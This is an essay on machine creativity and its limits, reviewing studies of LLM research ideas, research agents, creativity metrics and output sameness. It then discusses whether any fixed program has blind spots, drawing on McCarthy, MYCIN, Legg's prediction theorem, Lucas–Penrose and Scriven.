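Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is harder to divide. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied the strategy, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and carried ideas between groups of agents. The agents supplied the step that had stopped everyone else. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the work together. In Boden's terms, this looks like exploration of a space that Córdoba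 and Martínez-Zoroa had opened, and much human mathematics is done the same way.

The 722 manuscripts should be judged individually. A result with a Lean proof is very likely correct if someone has confirmed its statement, but the proof doesn't show whether an older paper already contains the result. Results without Lean proofs are still claims. For the Riemann hypothesis, the certificate makes the theorem look secure, and Alpöge gives Claude much of the credit for the proof, though not for the choice of approach.

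## Where does machine creativity fall short?

In most of these discoveries, people chose the problem and a computer could check the answer. Much creative work lacks these conditions. A researcher has to decide what is worth trying, and no program can check whether a metaphor is any good. Language models look weaker on tasks like these, but how much weaker depends a lot on which people researchers compare them with.

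### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large blind comparison of human and machine research ideas. They recruited 49 researchers who study language software, and each wrote up one idea for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote every idea in one style, and in a small check, experts could tell the human ideas from the machine's only half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10. The machine's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' 4.84, a statistically significant difference.

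The researchers' ideas probably weren't their best. Most of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half ranked near the top and bottom, the halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

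A novel idea may also turn out not to work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea from the earlier study. The machine had produced 24 of the ideas and humans the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which new reviewers scored blind.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
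|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. The machine's ideas also ended with lower scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The follow-up therefore removes the machine's lead but doesn't establish that the experts had better ideas.

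Part of the drop came from unrealistic plans. Six of the machine's ideas called for people to evaluate the results, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of those plans, to have native speakers of several languages rate the output, had been a main reason for the idea's high excitement scores. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusion. A bigger reason seems to be that the second group of reviewers saw actual results, including weak comparisons and high running costs that the first group had mostly overlooked. Even the novelty score fell by a point, although the researchers had changed only details of the experiments, so the first reviewers may have been scoring the ideas on what they promised.

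Both studies used a 2024 model and covered only prompting methods, so they say little about how good the ideas of newer models are.

### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on complete projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

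The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The researchers gave these papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the original authors started with. But the agents tested them on small datasets, often ones they had made up, and gave up on the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". An AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

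The agents' two papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality. That wasn't their lowest mark, and neither paper scored higher for quality, clarity or significance. This suggests to me that the agents mainly lacked judgement about which ideas deserved a proper test. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the failure a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a habit of getting stuck on one view.

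The AI reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but also minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. A search that used such reviews to evaluate its results would probably keep sound but dull work.

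Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the failures, so the first model and its software were probably not to blame. The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and nobody gave another expert the same six days. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

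### Do all the models give the same answers?

Ideas can each look new and still closely resemble one another. The system in the 2024 study generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after Si and colleagues removed near-duplicates.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, made a similar complaint about models from different companies. They asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. To measure likeness, they used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, and compared two lists $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

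$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 for 79% of prompts.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) got almost the same average, 0.805, from 15 other models but disagreed about what it means. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 time metaphors. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, so the answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones, not two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer's team tried.

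Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with answers to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues compared it with answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically score 0.70 to 0.72 because they share a topic, a length and a style, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs did, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. Those answers are still more alike than the shared topic, length and style would explain, but by much less than the original comparison suggested. The count of 200 distinct research ideas may be somewhat low for the same reason, since Si and colleagues also treated anything above 0.8 as a duplicate. However, they used different software to compare the texts and chose the threshold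 after inspecting examples by hand.

Neither study of metaphors shows that people would do better. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Nobody has asked one researcher for 4,000 ideas on the same topic, but the ideas would surely include a lot of repetition too.

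Changing the prompt helps to a degree. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to think of the metaphor that most models would produce and then choose a different approach. The commonest idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that had a recognisable main idea. They also calculated the effective number of ideas,

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of idea $i$. Four equally common ideas give $N = 4$, while one dominant idea and three rare ones give a number closer to 1. With the new prompt, $N$ rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. More of the answers also had no recognisable idea at all.

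This sameness does the most harm when millions of people take the first answer they get. It does less harm in a search like AlphaEvolve's, as long as a good candidate occasionally turns up.

### Scores that don't measure creativity

Comparing people and machines on a large scale requires an automatic score, and the available ones are poor. Rare wording, for example, is a clue to creativity but a bad substitute for reading the text. In the ratings that Saakyan and colleagues gathered, the odds of a creative rating roughly doubled with each standard deviation of rarity. Raters still did not judge the rarest phrases creative about 91% of the time, though only 7% of all the ratings marked a phrase as novel.

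Another option is to have a language model judge creativity. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories that people had written in response to prompts and 100 from five language models. Human raters, who didn't know which stories were which, gave the human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, which is no real difference. The model judge gave every machine story a 5.

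The judge did little better at ranking the human stories. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, its creativity ratings agreed with people's at 0.23 and its surprise ratings at 0.01. This was partly because it gave nearly all the stories high marks, so its ratings barely separated them. The Creativity Index, a formula that scores text higher when it doesn't overlap with the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human creativity ratings.

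*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared four automatic measures of creativity on plots, practical problems and research papers, and found that the measures often disagreed. A model judge that evaluated the same item three times was consistent in only 40% of cases. The Creativity Index clearly separated creative from uncreative plots, but Lu and colleagues had labelled the human plots creative and the machine plots uncreative, so a measure could pass that test just by recognising machine writing.

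In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) tested 24 language models and 24 students on inventing words and metaphors. The models scored higher, 0.52 to 0.48, but the scoring tool relied partly on GPT-4, and the students were writing in a second language. If model judges favour machine text, such a small lead isn't much evidence that the models were more creative.

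Saakyan and colleagues found that the odds of a writer rating a phrase as creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human authors. The raters were expert readers, which makes this result more trustworthy, but it covers only five passages from each model. The human passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, whereas the people in Tutone's study were posting stories online, and the models matched them. If the two results are comparable at all, these models wrote about as creatively as keen amateurs and less creatively than some of the best published authors.

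Automatic judging may still work for narrower questions. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out the novel phrases in a passage instead of scoring the whole, and how many it found helped predict which of two passages expert writers preferred.

### Is it only recombination?

People often explain these limits by saying that a trained model can only rearrange its training data. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli have worked out fairly precisely what that means for one type of image generator.

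A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, a network looks at the noisy image $x_t$ and estimates the clean image behind it. If it had learned to do this perfectly from training images $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the estimate would be a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - a_t x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

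Here $a_t$ is how much of the image remains and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise. As the noise shrinks, one image takes nearly all the weight and the process ends with a copy of it, so a perfect learner of this kind would never produce a new picture.

Kamb and Ganguli traced the novelty to two restrictions in convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. Each point in the output depends only on a small area around it, and the network applies the same rule everywhere. Each area therefore ends up matching a patch from some training image, but neighbouring areas can match different images. If a picture had 16 patches and each could come from any of 1,000 images, there would be $10^{48}$ combinations, though the edges would fit together in far fewer. A formula based on these two restrictions closely predicted the images that small trained networks produced from the same noise.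 It also explains why some pictures have extra limbs, since the network doesn't coordinate distant patches. The formula was less accurate for networks that also connect distant parts of the image.

So recombination describes these small networks well, and it is one of Boden's three kinds of creativity. The result doesn't apply to language models, which work differently.

Training language models to predict one word at a time is often suspected of limiting their creativity. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues argued in 2025 that this training is short-sighted for tasks that need a creative leap. In one of their small puzzles, a model trains on sequences that name two siblings and then their parent, and has to produce new correct ones. The sensible method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But during training, the model always has both siblings available when it predicts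 the parent, so it can learn to look up the parent from them and never learn to plan. Models trained to predict several words at once produced more sequences that were both new and correct.

Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Galton's Law of Mediocrity*, blame the same training for bland advertising. They had models shorten about 1,000 advertising ideas by up to 95%, and the metaphors and jokes disappeared before the facts about the product. But they compared the results with the original ideas and not with versions shortened by people, who would probably also drop the jokes if they had to cut an advertisement to a sentence or two.

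Nagarajan's puzzles are better evidence because they isolate the cause. They show that training a model to predict one word at a time can prevent planning, but not that it always does. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained mainly this way, yet it represented the word "rabbit" before it wrote the line ending with that word. Companies also train their models further by rewarding complete answers. If the fault lies in how people train these models, it isn't a limit on programs in general.

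### Has a machine changed the rules?

Critics can accept all these discoveries and still say that machines only explore spaces that people opened. Dinu and colleagues draw a related distinction between creativity that uses a language's fixed rules in new ways and creativity that extends them. After a short reading of the answers, they judged that the students leaned towards extending the rules and the models towards using the fixed ones. The evidence is weak because it comes from 48 participants giving answers of up to five words, and no participant actually changed the rules of English.

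A stricter test could start from Boden's example of benzene. Like Kekulé, a machine would have to break an assumption that people in a field relied on, and those people would have to find the result worth building on. The test could also require the machine to have chosen the problem itself.

Move 37 comes closest on the first two counts, because it defied professional opinion and then changed it. It counts as transformation if the conceptual space is the accepted way of playing Go, but not if the space is the rules of the game, which the move obeyed. Boden describes a conceptual space as an accepted style of thinking, so the first reading is defensible. The proof about Navier–Stokes is a more important result but a worse candidate, because its strategy was already in use.

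The case for machine creativity is weaker if the machine also has to choose the problem. POET invents its own obstacle courses, but within a format that people designed. The system in the 2024 study proposed its own projects, but on seven topics that Si and colleagues picked. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the questions. I don't know of a clear case in which a machine changed a field by solving a problem it chose outside any list or format that people had given it.

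A critic who uses this test to deny that machines are creative has to say the same of nearly everyone, because very few people would pass it either. Most chemists never do anything like what Kekulé did, and we still call many of them creative. The 49 researchers in the 2024 study had published an average of 12 papers each, and the highest average novelty score for any of their ideas was 7 out of 10, compared with 8.3 for the machine's best. Even a very novel way of prompting a language model is a much smaller achievement than a new branch of chemistry.

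The critic could reply that the fair comparison is between machines as a group and people as a group, because people founded every field. That seems right, and on that comparison people are far ahead. But people have had thousands of years, whereas language models have been doing research for only a few years, mostly on questions that someone assigned to them.

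## Must every fixed set of rules have a blind spot?

The belief that people can always eventually beat a machine assumes that the machine's rules have a gap. The gap might be practical, because the world is too varied for any list of rules to cover, or logical, because anyone who knows a definite set of rules can construct a case that defeats it.

### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one. Turing asked what the driver should do if a fault makes both appear together. Stopping is probably safest, but it may cause another difficulty later. He thought nobody could write rules of conduct to cover every situation, even just those involving traffic lights.

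John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, met the same difficulty when he tried to write such rules. In 1960 he had proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. In *Circumscription*, he called the difficulty the qualification problem. A rule for crossing a river by rowing boat has to require that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. Adding such conditions eventually makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another.

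McCarthy illustrated this with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. They can all get across in eleven crossings. McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who proposes walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, which nothing in the puzzle excludes. Once you rule that out, the dunce suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. If you lose patience and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

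Most people never consider the bridge or the monster. McCarthy wanted a program to do the same by assuming that nothing prevents the use of the boat unless the known facts imply that something does. His rule for this, circumscription, is

$$\big[A(\Phi) \wedge \forall x\,(\Phi(x)\rightarrow P(x))\big] \rightarrow \forall x\,(P(x)\rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

Here $A(P)$ stands for the known facts about some property $P$, such as being an obstacle to using the boat. If another property $\Phi$ also fits those facts, and everything with $\Phi$ has $P$ too, the rule lets the program conclude that only things with $\Phi$ have $P$. For example, if the only known facts are that A, B and C are blocks, the program concludes that there are no other blocks. If the fact that D is a block is added later, the program drops that conclusion. In ordinary logic, an extra premise never invalidates a proof.

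Circumscription saves the programmer from listing every possible obstacle, but unlisted obstacles can still exist. McCarthy wrote that its conclusions are correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. This is a safe assumption in a puzzle, which by convention mentions everything relevant, but at a real river the conclusion is only a conjecture. An opponent who has secretly drilled a hole in the boat benefits from the assumption that no relevant fact is missing.

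### Brittle experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which applied hundreds of hand-written rules to a specialised task. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called nearly all of them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually didn't recognise their own limits.

His main example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Doctors answered its questions about the patient's symptoms and test results, and it then recommended antibiotics. Each of its rules specified a pattern and an action to take when the pattern matched. Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

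MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but had no way to represent illness or death. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. When a user named a bacterium that wasn't in its rules, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". That failure was inconvenient but fairly safe, because the doctor could see it. The cholera advice is a better example of a blind spot, because it looked just like MYCIN's good advice.

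Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, had drawn much broader conclusions in the 1960s. His colleague Seymour Papert attacked them in a furious draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), and separated three claims. One was that computers are limited in principle: people can respond to an indefinite number of situations, but a computer has only finitely many states, so people will sometimes do better than any computer could. The others were that AI research had stagnated after some early successes, and that programs for chess, translation and recognising faces would not get much further.

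Papert replied that words like "indefinite" were too vague to support the first claim. Computers have limits, but people share some of them, such as being unable to draw a round square. Knowing that a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless someone can say where it is. The number of states hardly limits a computer in practice, because Turing put the figure for the Manchester computer of 1950 at about $10^{50{,}000}$, far more than the number of situations anyone could meet in a lifetime.

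Responding to the claim of stagnation, Papert complained that Dreyfus discussed chess programs as if nothing had happened since 1960. That year, a child beat a program that its programmers hadn't finished debugging. A newer program beat Dreyfus himself while his paper was in press. According to Papert, Dreyfus repeatedly took the failure of one method to show that the problem had no solution.

Papert was hostile to Dreyfus, but the history of chess programs supports Papert on this point. Dreyfus's criticism holds up better if we read it as applying only to programs made of hand-written rules. In 1984 McCarthy, one of the field's founders, still thought that researchers understood common sense "only very partially" and that expressing it formally had proved very difficult.

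### What learning from data changed

A learned system doesn't need anyone to finish the list. A language model's training text includes many accounts of cholera that put replacing lost fluids first, so the model is likely to give that advice even though nobody wrote a rule for it. It can also often handle combinations of circumstances that no programmer considered. Learning has removed much of the brittleness that McCarthy described.

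Training hasn't covered every case. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{400}$ possible strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but even the sensible ones far outnumber anything in a training set of a few trillion words. On nearly all of them, the system has to extend what it learned from other cases, and training corrects only the mistakes that appear while it is under way. Turing expected something like this when he wrote that learned processes never produce a completely certain result, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them.

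Learning also made the gaps harder to find. Someone could read MYCIN's rules and notice that they didn't mention death. Nobody can read through billions of weights in the same way, so people look for blind spots mainly by testing, and passing many tests doesn't show that there are none. Turing made a similar point about the laws that might govern human behaviour. He wrote that we know of no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough and that there were no such laws.

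The practical argument gives good reason to expect blind spots in any system that must handle an open-ended world. It doesn't prove that a particular system has one, and it doesn't apply to small closed worlds like noughts and crosses, where an author can check every position.

### A sequence for every predictor

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018; first appeared in 2006) replaces this expectation with a proof for one kind of task, predicting the next bit in a sequence. A predictor here is a program that reads the bits so far, each 0 or 1, and guesses the next one. It always gives an answer, but there is no limit on how long it can take. It learns a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are right.

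Legg proved that for every such predictor $p$, there is a sequence that it gets wrong every time, and that a program can generate this sequence. The program runs the predictor and does the opposite:

$$x_1 = 1 - p(\text{nothing}), \quad x_2 = 1 - p(x_1), \quad x_3 = 1 - p(x_1x_2), \quad \dots$$

Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie.

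| Bits so far | More common bit | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | tie | 0 | 1 |

The result is 101010… for ever. The predictor never gets a single bit right, although a child could continue the sequence.

A slightly better predictor guesses that each bit will repeat the one two places earlier, and guesses 0 for the first two. On 101010… it gets only the first bit wrong. But another sequence makes every guess wrong. The predictor first guesses 0 twice, so the sequence starts 11. It then guesses 1 twice, so the next bits are 00, and continuing this way gives 11001100…. A predictor that looks back four places predicts both of these sequences correctly after the first four bits, but fails on 1111000011110000…. Each predictor in this series handles the sequences that defeated the earlier ones, but is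 defeated by a pattern twice as long.

A more powerful predictor therefore has to be more complex in the Kolmogorov sense, which measures the length of the shortest program. The program for the bad sequence $\omega$ consists of the predictor plus a short fixed instruction to reverse its guesses, so

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

Suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence that a program of up to $n$ bits can generate. It can't learn $\omega$, so $\omega$ needs a program longer than $n$ bits, and so $K(p)$ is greater than $n - c$. No short program can learn every sequence of moderate complexity, even with unlimited data and computing time.

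Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits can learn to predict every sequence generated by a program of up to $n$ bits. It runs all these programs in parallel and predicts the next bit from one whose output matches the bits so far. Some of the programs get stuck and never print enough bits, so the predictor must also contain the number of programs that print for ever, and it waits until that many have printed enough. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but the method is impractical because for $n = 100$ it might have to run about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs.

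Length alone doesn't make a predictor good, and a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right every time once the tosses end. But a simple predictor can't learn every sequence up to that complexity.

Random guessing helps the predictor only partly. If the predictor tosses a coin or guesses with weighted probabilities, the opposing program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and choose that one, so the predictor does no better than chance. But that is much better than being wrong every time, and in a game it may be enough to avoid a loss.

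Someone with a copy of a language model could apply the same construction to words by checking which word the model rated most likely at each step and writing a different one. The model's top prediction would be wrong every time, but the text would probably read badly, and nobody would gain much from writing it.

Legg's theorem guarantees a failure because the right answer depends on the machine's guess. In many tasks the answer doesn't depend on the guess. The sum of 36 and 59 is the same whatever a calculator prints, and an opponent can't beat a noughts-and-crosses program that plays correctly, even by knowing its next move. This kind of blind spot also does no harm until the machine meets a sequence it can't predict. An opponent could produce one by running the machine's program and doing the opposite of what it predicts, but the weather doesn't react to a forecaster's program this way.

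### Lucas's contest

The best-known argument of this kind is that a human mind can find a weakness in any machine. It relies on a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements. Kurt Gödel published the theorem in 1931. If a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and includes ordinary addition and multiplication, then it has a formula that in effect states "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove this formula, a contradiction would follow. So a consistent system can't prove it, and the formula is true because that is what it states.

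In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) applied this to computers. A machine with definite rules and starting assumptions, he argued, corresponds to a formal system, and each statement it produces as true corresponds to a theorem of that system. He argued that a person can construct the system's Gödel formula and see that it is true, while the machine can't produce it. Lucas called this formula the machine's "Achilles' heel".

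Lucas described the argument as a game in which his opponent, the mechanist, moves first. The mechanist presents a machine that is supposed to match the human mind, and Lucas finds its Gödel formula. The mechanist may add that formula to the machine's axioms, but the result is a different machine with a new Gödel formula. The mechanist might instead build in a procedure for adding one Gödel formula after another without end. That procedure is itself a finite rule, so the machine that includes it still has a formula it can't prove. Lucas wins if the mechanist always has to replace the machine he has presented.

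Turing had already published a theorem about the limits of computers that is easier to prove than Gödel's. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a look back at his original paper, Lucas (2003) explains that he chose Gödel's theorem because it shows that the formula is true as well as unprovable, and he thought that questions of truth bear on the nature of mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the second, he applied it to programs. Suppose that mathematicians rely on a procedure $A$ to show that certain programs never stop. Given the numbers $q$ and $n$, $A$ stops only if it has correctly established that program number $q$ never stops on input $n$. Running $A$ on the pair $(n, n)$ requires only one input number, so it is itself one of the numbered programs, say number $k$. On input $k$, program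 $k$ runs $A$ on $(k, k)$. If it stopped, $A would have correctly established that program $k$ never stops on input $k$, which is a contradiction. This argument shows that program $k$ never stops on input $k$, which $A$ can't establish.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians don't use any procedure they could know to be reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he also inferred that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. Someone could accept his argument about programs but reject these further claims.

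### Does the person really win?

Turing had considered an argument of this kind in 1950. He accepted that we feel genuinely superior when we find a question a machine gets wrong, but he didn't think the feeling was very important, because we often give wrong answers ourselves. He also pointed out that this "petty triumph" is over only one machine. Nobody can triumph over all machines at once, and another machine may well answer the question that the first got wrong.

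Lucas replied that this missed the point. He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and a single difference is enough to show that they aren't, even over a question he admitted was niggling. That is a fair defense of his own thesis. But people who want to outwit a machine are asking about superiority, and Turing's objection still holds for them, because a chess program doesn't play any worse for being unable to prove its Gödel formula.

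Lucas's argument also works only if both the machine and the person are consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel formula. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second theorem), so if people are such systems, they can't prove theirs either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", since we drop a contradiction when we notice it and don't go on to believe everything that follows from it. That describes careful people quite well, but resolving to avoid contradictions doesn't guarantee that none remain.

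The requirement matters even more with language models. Lucas had in mind a machine that outputs only what its rules prove. A chatbot can write out the Gödel formula of any system and call it true, and may later call the same formula false. The arithmetic units it runs on follow exact rules, but its sentences aren't theorems of a consistent system, so Lucas's method doesn't identify a sentence it can't produce.

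Learning doesn't remove a machine's blind spot either. Legg's result applies to predictors however much they learn, and Lucas could treat a rule for adopting new axioms as part of the machine. Turing doesn't seem to have thought otherwise. Abramson (2008) argues in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* that Turing introduced learning machines to answer Lovelace's objection, not the mathematical one.

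Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that Lucas has to understand a machine's rules in detail before he can construct its Gödel formula. If the human mind is a machine, its rules may be so complicated that nobody could ever understand them that well. So Lucas's argument shows at most that either no formal system captures everything people can prove in arithmetic, or one does and people can't understand it. Lucas answered that he could get help from other mathematicians and computers. That might work in principle, but it makes the contest look less like one between a mind and a machine.

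In his reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley called the original argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and used the same trick against Lucas, with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted this sentence, which makes it true. So there is a truth that he can't consistently assert, although anyone else can. Philosophers still dispute whether this ordinary English sentence is a proper parallel to a formula of arithmetic. If it is, then Lucas has a blind spot too, and it shows no more about his intelligence than a Gödel formula shows about a machine's.

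### What an exploiter would need

All these constructions start from the opponent's rules. Legg's program contains the predictor and runs it before outputting each bit. Lucas needs a full description of the machine. Someone using either method in a real contest would need the opponent's program and enough computing power to run it before their own move is due.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) imagined a person who wants above all to do something that a certain predictor hasn't predicted. If this person, the avoider, knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it, the avoider can reproduce the prediction, even if it is kept secret, and then do something else. For example, if the predictor's information implied that the avoider would turn left, the avoider would work this out and turn right, making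 the prediction false. Scriven concluded that such behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if exact laws govern it, and he thought that a computer could easily be made to behave the same way.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument assumes the predictor and the avoider can both do enough calculation. The predictor's failure is significant only if it could have finished predicting the avoider, and the avoider's trick works only if the avoider can finish reproducing that prediction. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose, as a simple case, that each has to go through every step the other takes and then add one more. If the avoider takes a million steps, the predictor needs 1,000,001, but then the avoider needs 1,000,002, and so on, so no pair of numbers is enough for both.

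David Lewis and Jane Richardson saw no reason to think that the predictor and the avoider could ever both finish their calculations. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is right, and if only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess. They accepted that any possible predictor can be escaped by some possible avoider, but rejected Scriven's stronger conclusion that one avoider could escape every possible predictor.

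Legg's theorem has the same form. Every predictor is defeated by some sequence, but no computable sequence defeats every predictor, because a predictor can contain the program that generates the sequence. To outwit a machine by this method, a person must therefore be able to do slightly more computing than the machine does. This is easy against the majority predictor, which only counts bits. Nobody could do it by hand against a large network, but someone with a copy of the network and a suitable computer could run the copy.

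An easier way to outwit a fixed program is to ask it the same question beforehand and get the answer it will give in the contest. Someone who can do this doesn't need to see its code. Shannon's chess player relies on this when repeating last week's winning moves, because the earlier game showed how the machine would reply.

Reproducing a prediction isn't always worth the effort. Scriven calculated that with $n$ options, someone who chooses at random surprises the predictor with probability $(n-1)/n$. Reproducing the prediction raises this to 1, which adds only $1/n$ of the value of a surprise. That is half with two options but a hundredth with 100. Random choice is therefore a good way to avoid being predicted when there are many options, but it doesn't help anyone find the moves that a particular opponent handles badly.

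He also advised a predictor who has secretly learned something useful about an opponent to save that knowledge until there is a lot to gain, because using it may reveal it. The same applies to an exploit against a program whose owners can retrain it.

### Are people exempt?

Legg's construction also works against people. If a person's next guess depends only on what they have seen so far, then some sequence makes that person wrong every time, even if no program could imitate them. An experimenter could produce this sequence by asking the person to guess each bit aloud and then showing the opposite one. Scriven proposed a similar test, with the roles reversed, to prove his own freedom of choice. Someone announces whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. A person whose guesses are partly random can do no better than chance against someone who knows the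 odds of each guess.

Human rules of conduct also have gaps, as Turing's example of the traffic lights shows. People rely on something like McCarthy's circumscription when they assume that a boat has no hole in it, and confidence tricksters depend on such assumptions. Lucas thought that a conscious mind has no Achilles' heel because it can reflect on its own performance without becoming a different mind. But reflection doesn't stop an optical illusion from making two equal lines look different, even to people who know about the illusion.

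People do have a practical advantage because nobody has a copy of their program. An attacker with a copy of a fixed program can reset it to the same state a million times and try a different move each time. Nobody can do that to a person, who remembers earlier attempts and may get suspicious or bored.

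## Can a fixed program be unbeatable even when its rules are known?

Someone with a copy of a fixed program can study it for as long as they like, but this helps only if the program has a weakness. A correct noughts-and-crosses program has none, and some much larger games, including some where players hold hidden cards, also have fixed strategies that nobody can beat.

### Rock, paper, scissors

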